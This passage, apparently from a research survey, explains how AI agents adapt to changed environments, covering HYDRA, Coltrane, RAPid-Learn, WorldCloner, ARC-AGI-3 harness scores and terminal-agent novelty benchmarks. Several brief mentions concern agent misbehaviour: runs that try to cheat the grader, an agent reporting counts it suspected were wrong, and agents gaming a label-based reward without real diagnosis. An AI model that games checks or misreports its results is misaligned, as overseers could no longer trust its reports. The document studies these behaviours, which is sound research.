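5. Otherwise, it searches for a repair. Each permitted change adds a fixed amount to one quantity or subtracts it. HYDRA simulates the same plan again under each changed model and recalculates the score. It builds on the most promising changes until the score falls below the threshold.
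6. It plans with the repaired model from then on.

For a sequence of n states, the general form of the score is

C = (1/n) · Σ γⁱ · ‖observed stateᵢ − expected stateᵢ‖,

where γ lies between 0 and 1. Small errors accumulate during a plan, so the score gives less weight to later states.

HYDRA needs so little experience because, in the fifth step, it tests every candidate against a recording it already has. Searching through many candidates therefore takes computing time but no further attempts at the task. In CartPole, the model's value for the cart's mass starts at 1, and each permitted change adds or subtracts 1. After the actual mass rose to 10, one search added 9 to the model's value and reduced the inconsistency to 0.0068, below the threshold of 0.009.

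The search took 19 seconds, but a restricted version that changes only one quantity per repair averaged 1.3 seconds. Mohan and colleagues justify this restriction with an argument from machine diagnosis. If faults occur independently, two at once are much rarer than one. For instance, if two faults each have a 1% chance of occurring, both occur together only 0.01% of the time. The argument doesn't apply to an accident that causes several faults, such as a fall that bends a robot's wheel and knocks its camera out of line.

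### Two explanations for the same fall

Suppose an agent drops an object from rest. Its model gives gravity as 9.8 m/s², so it expects the object to fall ½ × 9.8 × 1² = 4.9 m in one second, but the object falls 6.0 m. Solving ½ × g × 1² = 6.0 gives g = 12 m/s², which makes the model match the observation exactly.

Suppose an object released by a gripper falls 6.0 m in the first second instead of the expected 4.9 m. Gravity may have increased from 9.8 to 12 m/s², or it may be unchanged and the gripper may have pushed the object downwards at 1.1 m/s as it let go. This one measurement cannot distinguish the two explanations, but a longer fall can. After two seconds, the object will have fallen 24 m if gravity has changed and 21.8 m if the gripper pushed it.

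Until the agent makes such a test, its choice of repair may depend on details of the search, such as the step sizes its designers chose. In Angry Birds, HYDRA can change gravity in steps of 0.1 and the bird's velocity in steps of 1, and its search favours repairs with fewer steps. With the same step sizes in the falling-object example, the search would need 22 steps to bring gravity from 9.8 to 12, while a single step in velocity would give a fall of 5.9 m. If the threshold tolerated an error of 0.2 m, the search would probably stop there and identify the gripper as the cause, even if gravity had changed.

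Whether the wrong diagnosis matters depends on the task. Either repair is good enough if every fall lasts one second, but for a later fall of two seconds, the faulty repair predicts a distance of 21.6 m instead of 24 m.

The same ambiguity exists in CartPole, where a cart ten times heavier responds almost like a normal cart pushed one tenth as hard. When Mohan and colleagues made the pushes four times stronger, HYDRA sometimes chose a wrong repair after the first episode and corrected it after more episodes. An agent that repairs its model therefore has to treat each repair as provisional and keep comparing its predictions with results.

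### What repair achieved

As with the heavier cart, HYDRA recovered quickly when the pushes became twice as strong, performing perfectly again within a couple of episodes. A fixed version of the planner lost 80–90% of its reward and never recovered. HYDRA estimated the new force at 20 or 21 newtons, and the true value was 20.

HYDRA can also take advantage of a helpful change. In a Minecraft-like game where the agent crafts a pogo stick, Mohan and colleagues increased the number of logs the agent gets from a tree. HYDRA detected the extra logs in its first episode, revised the number in its model and found shorter plans. An agent that repairs its model only when a plan fails would have missed them. HYDRA's average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000.

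All these changes affected quantities that HYDRA's designers had listed as repairable. The results therefore show what repair can do when the list includes the right quantity, but give little evidence of how often it will. HYDRA also depends on a suitable threshold, which its designers set by hand. Chao and colleagues' agent for the simulated air mission was built on HYDRA, and it raised false alarms in the most realistic simulator.

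Mohan and colleagues do not guarantee that the search will find a repair or that a repaired model is correct. A safety proof for the original model does not cover the repaired one, so engineers would have to check the proof again after each repair.

### Editing the rules

*Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose model of the environment is code in an ordinary programming language. When the environment changes, the agent uses probabilistic program synthesis to search for altered versions of the code that make the new observations likely. Holder and colleagues describe the aim as finding minimal changes to the model. Because the model is a program, an edit can in principle alter a formula or a condition as well as a number.

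Monopoly shows why this flexibility is useful and why it makes diagnosis harder. Suppose a player lands on a red property and pays twice the usual rent. Rents may have doubled everywhere, only on red properties, or only for players who have just passed Go. Each explanation fits the observation and requires only a small edit to the code for paying rent. An agent limited to a list of adjustable numbers might be able to change only the general level of rents, so it would have fewer wrong explanations to choose from but might not have the right one. Coltrane keeps refining its diagnosis as more observations arrive.

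The agent then plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations in the revised model and concentrates on the promising ones. Coltrane also adapts its heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide this search. This matters because an agent with a correct model can still lose if it misjudges positions, as KataGo did.

Loyall and colleagues report that Coltrane restored its performance to the original level, and sometimes exceeded it, in a formal external evaluation and in their own demonstrations. They tested it on Monopoly and on VizDoom, a test environment based on the shooting game Doom. Outside evaluation is especially valuable for Monopoly because a developer who picked the changes could make the same agent look strong or weak, as shown by the planner's uneven win rates in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*.

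### Learning a replacement for a failed step

Repair fails when no permitted change to the model explains what happened. *RAPid-Learn* handles this case by leaving the planning model unchanged and learning a new way to carry out the failed step. Each operator in the plan has an executor, a lower-level routine that performs it. After running an executor, the agent checks whether the operator's expected effects have occurred. If not, it starts reinforcement learning at that point in the plan.

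The planner supplies the learner's reward. The agent receives 1,000 when it reaches a state that the failed step should have produced, or one that would let it skip ahead, if the planner can find a way from there to the goal. If no such plan exists, the reward is −350 and the attempt ends. Every other step has a reward of −1. The penalty of 350 stops the agent from learning, for example, to get through an obstacle by using up materials it needs later. Once the agent has a successful policy, it stores the policy as a new executor and uses it whenever the same operator fails.

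A robot at the locked D1 would get its reward for reaching R2 by any route that still let it deliver the box. It might learn to fetch a key or use another door, but it would not need to relearn how to push the box, because the planner would handle the rest of the task.

*RAPid-Learn* tested three versions of the method in a crafting game and compared them with two ways of continuing to train a network. The table shows the average number of steps each agent took to adapt.

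| Change | RAPid-Learn, range of three versions | Network, policy and value function transferred | Network, only policy transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking trees requires an axe found nearby | 1,300–2,350 | 98,000 | 557,000 |
| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must find water | 4,400–8,610 | 167,000 | 790,000 |
| Both problems at once, with the axe and water already in hand | 4,020–6,930 | 176,000 | 808,000 |
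| Trees no longer give logs, but the agent can scrape planks from them | 1,720–6,820 | 68,600 | 193,000 |
| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree, and the agent must place a tap in front of it | 28,500–37,300 | Did not converge | Did not converge |

The networks had already learned the original game, succeeding in more than 96% of episodes, but RAPid-Learn typically adapted to the change in a tenth to a hundredth as many steps, or fewer. Most of this advantage probably comes from dividing up the task. The networks had to adjust a policy for the whole game, while RAPid-Learn had to learn only one part of the task and could rely on hand-written planning knowledge for the rest.

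When exploring, two of the three versions favour new objects, new actions and the operator that failed. The evidence that this helps is mixed. With the new kind of tree, the faster of these versions needed 28,500 steps and ordinary random exploration needed 37,300, but individual runs varied by about 20,000 steps. When the agent had to scrape planks, a change that introduced no new object, random exploration was the fastest and had the highest success rate, 96% against 86–87%.

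A learned executor repairs the agent's behaviour without improving the planner's model of the environment. The planner can call the new policy but has no description of why it works or what else it could be used for. *RAPid-Learn* leaves converting learned policies into planning operators to future work.

### Discovering new operators

Reinforcement learning is the last resort in an architecture from Tufts University. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, have the agent try cheaper explanations beforehand. If an operator produces only some of its expected effects, the agent records the effects it observed and plans again. If nothing happens at all, it can use five strategies, whose order may vary:

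1. Record that the operator has no effect, and look for a plan without it.
2. Repeat the operator, in case the failure was a fluke.
3. Guess a missing precondition, make it true and try again.
4. Try other operators on the same object, or the same operator on similar objects.
5. Learn a new executor with RAPid-Learn.

The agent's existing knowledge guides its guesses. Suppose the agent can no longer break trees with its bare hands. It already knows that it must hold a tool to break other materials, so "holding a tool" is a sensible precondition to test. If the guess works, the agent replaces the old operator with one that includes the new condition, and the planner can use it in later plans.

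At the locked door, the first strategy would let the robot find another way round if there were a second door. The second strategy would handle a door that sometimes jams. With the third, if the model already included keys and the relation "holding", the robot could learn that GOTHRU works when it holds the key, which would give it a correct new operator without any concept of a lock.

Goel and colleagues first tested the fifth strategy on four changes they had designed so that no other part of the architecture could handle them. Adding reinforcement learning raised the share of completed tasks from 0–5% to 10–59%. An outside team then tested the architecture on 288 changes, including 72 it had kept secret from the developers. There, adding reinforcement learning raised the completion rate only from 64.4% to 66.6%, with each version run once. Either few of the 288 changes required a new executor,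 or the agent often ran out of time to learn one. Tests designed to demonstrate a component can therefore greatly overstate what it adds overall.

### Learned rules and imagined experience

HYDRA and the Tufts architecture start with hand-written models. WorldCloner, the agent in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, learns its symbolic model from experience and uses it to retrain a neural policy. Each rule in the model has an action, the range of states in which it applies, and the change it produces.

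For example, if a robot in a corridor moves forward from position 2 to position 3, WorldCloner creates a rule that "forward" adds 1 to the robot's position when it is at position 2. If the robot later moves forward from position 5 to position 6, WorldCloner widens the rule to cover positions 2 to 5. This assumes that positions 3 and 4 behave in the same way. If the robot then hits a closed door at position 4 and does not move, WorldCloner splits the rule into one for positions 2 and 3 and one for position 5, and adds a rule that "forward" changes nothing at position 4.

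After training, WorldCloner stops learning until its rules begin to fail. It reports a novelty when the same rule makes two wrong predictions in a row, or when predictions for the same state fail on more than two consecutive visits. It then updates its rules and uses them to simulate the changed environment. The policy trains on 60% real experience and 40% simulated, or "imagined," experience.

The study compares WorldCloner with PPO, which learns only from real experience, and DreamerV2, which has a neural model of the environment and trains its policy entirely on imagined experience. The table shows how many real steps each agent needed after the change to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

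| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes safe, which opens a shortcut | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly, which closes a shortcut | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

All three agents continued from their earlier training, so these figures also do not show how adaptation compares with learning from scratch. WorldCloner needed roughly half as many real steps as PPO. In the two cases where both WorldCloner and DreamerV2 adapted, WorldCloner needed at least as many real steps but far less computation. After the change of key, it made 1.6 million policy updates, while DreamerV2 made 382 million.

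WorldCloner can correct a rule after a single observation but still needs a million steps to adapt, partly because it has to retrain a neural network, whereas HYDRA can make a new plan as soon as its model is right. WorldCloner's simulation is also limited to what its rules contain. When the yellow key stops working, WorldCloner can simulate failing at the door, but it cannot simulate opening the door with the blue key until it has done so in the real environment. When simulated experience made up more than 40% of the training, the agent did not fully recover.

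When lava becomes safe, nothing fails on the agent's usual route, so its rules still predict correctly there. WorldCloner and PPO both took more than 25,000 steps to react. DreamerV2's model still predicted that lava was deadly, so the agent avoided it and never gained the experience that would have corrected the model.

### Must an agent detect, then diagnose, then adapt?

Many accounts of novelty describe an agent that first detects a change, then diagnoses it, then adapts to it. Holder and colleagues, for instance, define open-world AI partly by the need to do these three tasks. The order seems logical because an agent has no reason to revise a model that still appears correct, and it may revise the wrong part if it doesn't know which part is wrong.

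The results of SAIL-ON do not fit this picture well. Besides finding that performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, Holder and colleagues report that diagnosis did not significantly improve the agents' ability to adapt. The tests of the Tufts architecture are consistent with the finding about detection:

| Version of the Tufts agent | Trials with correct detection | Score relative to the baseline's normal score (NRP) | Tasks completed after the change |
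|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning only | 83.3% | 73.5% | 64.4% |
| With a model of other agents' behaviour | 86.1% | 72.4% | 64.0% |
| With reinforcement learning | 84.7% | 74.2% | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 68.1% | 61.9% |

The version that detected the most changes performed worst after them. Goel and colleagues ran each version only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but there is no sign that better detection led to better performance.

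The pattern is stronger across different kinds of change. The version with only symbolic reasoning detected 61% of changes to other agents' actions and completed 94% of its tasks after them. It detected 92% of changes to the wider environment, such as wind that moves the player, but completed only 41% of its tasks after those. The Monopoly planner also won more games after the group of changes that it detected less often. This is probably because some changes are subtle but harmless, while others are obvious but hard to deal with. These comparisons therefore show that detection is a poor predictor of performance, though it may still be useful.

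An agent can also adapt without a diagnosis. In one Angry Birds test by Mohan and colleagues, hitting the lower pig brought down a platform, and the falling blocks shielded the other pig. HYDRA's simple strategy for such cases is to move the first task on its list to the end. It shot the pigs in the opposite order and began to win again, without working out anything about the platform. The agent without this strategy failed completely. In another test, HYDRA's vision system classified a new orange bird as a familiar red one and reported nothing new, but the agent could still play.

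*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* points out that an agent that never stops learning doesn't need to detect changes. The PPO agent in that study had no detector and adapted to all three changes, but it took about twice as many steps as WorldCloner. This slower adaptation is a reason to use detection and diagnosis.

The best evidence that diagnosis helps an agent recover is HYDRA's performance with the heavier cart. HYDRA diagnosed the change as an increase of 9 in the cart's mass, which let it recover within a few episodes, while a network that made no diagnosis was still performing poorly after hundreds. The two agents also differed in how they represented the environment and chose actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diagnosis. But HYDRA probably couldn't have recovered so quickly without identifying the quantity that had changed.

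The vision system in the Tufts architecture can flag an image as unfamiliar but cannot describe what is unfamiliar about it. Goel and colleagues write that changes detected only in this way are difficult to accommodate because the agent's recovery strategies require a symbolic description.

Early diagnosis can also help later. In one example, an unknown character offers the agent a pogo stick in exchange for the usual ingredients. Trading has no advantage over crafting, so the agent continues to craft its own. If crafting then stops working, the agent already knows another way to get a pogo stick and doesn't have to explore.

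These cases may differ from SAIL-ON's finding because of the kind of diagnosis the programme requested. In its final phase, agents had to describe each change using the hierarchy of eight types. An agent that correctly labels a change an "interaction" still does not know which value to revise or which action to try, whereas an agent that knows the cart is ten times heavier does.

Another possible reason is that investigating a change takes experiments, which use up actions, and the pogo-stick task deducts points for every action. Holder and colleagues describe a trade-off between the resources an agent uses for detection and those it uses for adaptation. Finding the right diagnosis also brings no benefit if the agent is resilient to the change or if several diagnoses lead to the same good action.

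Researchers could separate these explanations by giving an agent the correct diagnosis in half of its trials and withholding it in the other half. They could also vary the detail of the diagnosis, from the general type of change to the exact value that changed. Comparing agents that diagnose well with agents that do not, as SAIL-ON's results allow, does not separate the effect of diagnosis from the effects of other differences between the agents.

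So far, the evidence supports a weaker claim than a fixed order of diagnosis before adaptation. An agent can adapt before it diagnoses the change, or without diagnosing it, when it can make many attempts with few resources and a simple alternative works. A precise diagnosis is more useful when the agent can make only a few attempts, or when it has to use the repaired model in new situations. The two-second fall is one such situation, because only the agent that correctly identified gravity as the cause will predict it well.

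### What stays fixed

Each of these agents can change part of itself, but people decided which part.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | Values of listed quantities and the order of tasks | The list, the step sizes, the inconsistency score and its threshold |
| Coltrane | The program that describes the environment, and the search heuristics | The kinds of edit that the synthesis can produce |
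| RAPid-Learn | The executor for a failed operator | The sensors, the goal and the rule for giving rewards |
| Tufts architecture | Preconditions and effects of operators, and their executors | The formal language for facts and the set of recovery strategies |
| WorldCloner | Rules and policy | The features that describe a state, the available actions and the goal |

Some of these systems receive from outside the new terms that they appear to add to their vocabulary. In the tests of *RAPid-Learn*, the environment supplied the agent with new actions such as "place tree tap", and the agent's sensor already had a slot for every kind of object that could appear. WorldCloner can learn that a different key opens a door, but it receives the features "locked", "unlocked" and "open" in advance. Goel and colleagues say that an agent's means of representation set a hard limit on the novelties it can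 capture, and that they do not consider agents that could expand those means.

The fixed part often includes the test of whether a repair has worked. In Angry Birds, HYDRA's inconsistency score depends on which pigs survive and how high the bird flies. A new sideways wind could affect both, but the model has no quantity for wind, so the search could at best find a wrong value for gravity or launch speed that happened to give similar results. The score and the list of quantities limit what the adaptive part of the agent can achieve, as does the trajectory planner that no agent in *NovPhy* could revise.

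Designers can move this limit by letting the agent revise more of itself, for instance with a second procedure that adds quantities to the list. That procedure would need its own methods for proposing quantities and judging whether they help, and those methods would be fixed unless a third procedure could revise them. At some point the agent has to rely on something it does not change.

A fixed part can still be very general, since reinforcement learning can find a way past many obstacles that nobody listed. The sensors usually set a stricter limit. A robot that perceives only which room it is in and what it is holding may discover that door D1 opens when it carries the key, but it cannot learn to detect before setting off whether the door is locked.

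## Language-model agents in changed software and unfamiliar games

Unlike STRIPS, an agent built on a language model rarely lacks the concepts needed to describe a change, because the model's training text covers things like locks, keys and jammed doors. The agent can still miss the change or misjudge what has changed. Researchers have tested this with unfamiliar games, where it is clear from the start that the rules are unknown, and with changed software, where the agent starts with a strategy that normally works. By late 2026 the best models had mastered the main set of games. The evidence on changed software comes from somewhat older models and shows large drops in performance.

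### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games, released in March 2026. Agents receive neither instructions nor an objective (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). They see a grid of coloured cells, choose among the available actions, and have to work out what the objects do and what counts as winning. Later levels keep a game's basic mechanics but add new ones (*VISTA*, 2026), so an agent also has to revise what it learned earlier.

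The score rewards fast learning. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) gives the formula for each completed level as

level score = (actions a human needed / actions the agent needed)².

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. A low score is therefore ambiguous, because an agent could get about 8% by finishing every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline or by failing most levels.

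Every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The results table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, shows that scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 100%. Some smaller models from the same autumn still scored far lower, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

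These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its commands. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
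|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. Keeping a record of earlier work therefore helped more than thinking harder at each step. The model's parameters do not change during a game, so everything it learns about the game has to be in its history, and the agent loses some of that knowledge if the harness discards part of the history. LocoFormer's long memory helped it control unfamiliar robot bodies for the same reason.

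OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which set-up is fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in a harness that discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued for keeping the reasoning and summarising old context. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings lets people compare models fairly. That is a good reason for comparing models, but someone who deploys an agent deploys the harness too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses, so not all of its scores are comparable. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 scored 100% with a provider adapter, while the winning entry in ARC Prize's own competition, where solutions run offline, scored 72.56%.

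With the adapter, Astra learned these games faster than people do. ARC Prize reports that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Some of the earlier models' difficulty may have come from seeing the grid rather than working out the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cleared every level in text versions of five of the public games, although these were not exact copies because some of the puzzles are spatial.

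Mastering unfamiliar games does not show how an agent would respond to an unexpected change in a familiar task, such as a door that is now locked. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes how a pretrained model brings to a new game expectations from other video games about what objects mean and what counts as progress. These expectations save many actions when they are right, but when they are wrong, each further action reinforces the mistake. An agent has an obvious reason to test its assumptions in a game without instructions, but not when it has to start a web server, which agents have done successfully many times.

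### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested agents on changes of this kind in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. The agents work in a computer terminal, where they type commands and read the output. Each task has an instruction, an environment and a grader, which is a program that checks the result. A novelty changes only the environment. In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, which agents usually do with the command nohup. In the changed environment, nohup does not launch the server, but the server still starts without it.

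A random change to a computer would often make no difference to the task, or would make it impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore built a pipeline called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) that works backwards from successful runs. One model, GPT-5.5, fills all the roles:

1. It attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. It reads the runs and lists assumptions that they relied on but that the instruction did not guarantee, such as a folder being writable.
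3. It proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions. They may affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it may do, or how the environment responds.
4. It builds the changed environment and writes an adapted solution. The adapted solution has to pass the grader, and the original reference solution has to fail.
5. It attempts the changed task eight times without being told about the change, and at least one attempt has to succeed.
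6. It reads these attempts. AGNI rejects the change if any successful run shows no sign of adaptation, or if any run tries to cheat the grader.

AGNI thus defines novelty relative to a strategy, consistent with the definition based on violated assumptions. Singh and colleagues contrast this with earlier tests of language-model agents, which remove tools, alter tool interfaces, or disturb the files and running conditions. In most of those tests, researchers choose the kinds of change in advance, without checking whether a particular strategy depends on what they change.

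The changes targeted GPT-5.5's assumptions, but they rarely missed other models' strategies. In the changed tasks, the seven models that Singh and colleagues evaluated used the affected component in 91–99% of runs, and at most 2.7% of a model's successful runs avoided it. As in *NovPhy*, the changes leave little room for resilience, so the results mostly measure adaptation.

Singh and colleagues use two main measures. Let P_base be the success rate on the original tasks, P_novel the rate on the changed tasks, and P_disclosed the rate when the instruction states what has changed but not how to deal with it. Then

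adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

recovery fraction = (P_disclosed − P_novel) / (P_base − P_novel).

For example, if an agent succeeds on 90% of the original tasks, 50% of the changed tasks, and 80% of the changed tasks after disclosure, its adaptation gap is 40 points and its recovery fraction is 75%.

### What seven models lost

The evaluation used 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections. Each model attempted every task five times. The table shows success rates in per cent before and after the change.

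| Model | Endless Terminals (140 pairs) | TB-Lite (118 pairs) | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
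| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every set, and some rankings reversed. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat both Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored more than 12 points below both on the changed ones. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also changed places. As with the Atari agents, success in the normal environment only imperfectly predicted success after a change.

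The gap can mislead when models start with different success rates. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3's gap was 14.3 points and GPT-5.4-mini's was 29.3, but Mistral-Large-3 lost about two thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 39%. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend reading the gap alongside both success rates.

The gaps also do not measure how often changes in real software make agents fail. AGNI keeps only changes that break the original reference solution. It also excludes changes that GPT-5.5 never overcame in eight attempts, which removes the hardest cases and probably inflates GPT-5.5's scores. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the remaining changes at least four out of five for how plausibly they could occur in practice, so they are fairly realistic if its ratings are reliable.

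More reasoning usually helped. GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort, and its gap shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 improved from 65.5% without reasoning to 74.7% at medium effort, then dropped to 70.8% at high effort. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest gap on this set even though it ran without reasoning.

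Telling agents what had changed recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1%. This is close to the experiment missing from SAIL-ON, which would compare the same agent with and without a correct diagnosis. It is good evidence that precise information about a change helps. But besides supplying a diagnosis, disclosure removes the need to detect the change and comes before the agent has committed to a strategy. The unrecovered part of the gap, a little over a quarter, reflects the difficulty of coping with a known change.

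### Seeing a change without acting on it

Agents often saw evidence of a change but made little use of it. Singh and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-5.5 to label each step of the runs on changed Endless Terminals tasks. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was unexpected about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and found a strategy that overcame it in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

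Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach, or a superficial variation on it, in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 with none, so reasoning may explain part of the difference.

For every model, a change of strategy worked more often when it followed a diagnosis. Grok-4.20 completed the task in 64% of runs where it revised its strategy after a diagnosis and 20% of runs where it did so without one. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 96% and 68%. Some changes to the environment may be easier both to diagnose and to overcome, which would produce the same pattern. The judge could also see whether each run had passed. It was instructed not to infer a diagnosis from a pass, but knowing the outcome may still have influenced its labels.

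Some of the hardest changes produce no error message. In one task, the agent has to count how many lines in a set of logs contain ERROR, how many contain WARNING and how many contain INFO. The changed environment stores the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search returns zero for each word. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspect, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts. In another run, GPT-5.5, the stronger model overall, also treated the zeros as suspect, but repeated the search and reported them anyway.

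Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found a more extreme case of agents overlooking what they had seen. They placed a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, as a file called solution.sh or a documented command, and measured how often agents came across it and how often they did anything with it, such as reading or running it.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Runs that came across the solution | Runs that used it |
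|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Terminal work | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Everyday tasks in simulated apps | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

In AppWorld, GPT-OSS-120B read that a command "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of runs but called the command in only 0.5%. The crafting agents in *NovelGym* similarly ignored a useful chest, but a language model processes every observation before choosing its next action.

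It is unlikely that the agents deliberately refused to use the solution because they took it for a trap or regarded using it as cheating. Engländer and colleagues asked another language model to check the reasoning in runs where the agent had seen the solution but not used it, and they report that the reasoning did not mention the solution. When they put the solution in the prompt instead, agents used it. On Terminal-Bench, more reasoning effort also increased its use, from 18% to 46% of the runs in which agents came across it. However, training against cheating might still discourage an agent from opening such a file, even if its reasoning shows no sign of this. Planting a useful tool instead of an answer would avoid the problem.

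Giving agents a dedicated file editor as well as a command line raised their success on SWE-Bench but made them less likely to use a solution they had found. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor fall back on familiar ways of using it instead of examining their surroundings. An agent fine-tuned only on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2% of them on the first attempt, compared with 34.5% for an agent fine-tuned on a broader range of terminal tasks. With ten attempts each, the broadly trained agent did better (69.0% against 65.8%), which suggests that narrow training reduced the variety of approaches the other agent tried. Three attempts to train agents to use what they found did not work.

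Engländer and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning, all much weaker than the models that have since mastered ARC-AGI-3. Those newer models must be responding to unexpected observations in games, or they could not learn the rules so quickly. Game scores cannot show whether they do so equally well during routine work, when nothing prompts them to explore.

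### Training agents on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to adapt, using two reinforcement-learning methods. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, and ECHO also trains the model to predict the terminal's output. The table gives success rates on Endless Terminals tasks outside the training set. The last column divides the success rate on changed tasks by the rate on the original ones.

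| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half ordinary tasks and half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, each task in both its ordinary and changed version | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
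| As in the row above, with the agent labelling the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary training with GRPO widened the gap between success on the original and changed tasks from 29.2 to 45.8 points. Success on changed tasks was a fifth of success on the original tasks both before and after training, so the agent improved on both in proportion and did not become relatively more fragile. Replacing half of the ordinary training tasks with changed ones raised success on unseen changed tasks from 11.1% to 27.6%, while success on the original tasks barely fell.

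ECHO achieved nearly the same success on changed tasks without training on any of them. One possible explanation is that learning to predict what a command will print helps an agent recognise a surprising result. The experiment does not test this directly, and ECHO also improved performance on the original tasks.

The labels in the last row are execute, inspect, diagnose, revise and verify. Asking an already trained agent to choose one for each action raised its success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, and training it with the labels from the start raised it to 37.9%. Rewarding the labelled behaviour directly was much less useful. With one such reward, agents labelled an action "diagnose" or "revise" soon after a failure in 88.2% of cases, up from 31.5%, but success on changed tasks fell to 25.1% and the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%. The reward depended on labels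 and on patterns in the commands, and could not check whether a diagnosis was correct.

The gains from training on changed tasks carried over only weakly to another collection, TB-Lite, where Qwen3-8B's success on changed tasks rose from 2.7% to between 4.1% and 5.0%. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 2.9% to 5.5% on TB-Lite and from 24.6% to 35.5% on Endless Terminals. The test tasks were new to the agents, but the same pipeline produced the changes for both training and testing, so the results do not show how the agents would handle other kinds of change.

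Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether agents recover from single, curated changes in terminal tasks. The results do not show that agents would adapt reliably to several changes at once, in very long tasks or in open-ended deployment. They used language models to help build and judge the tests, which may have introduced biases that their checks missed, and computing costs limited the training experiments to a few models and settings.

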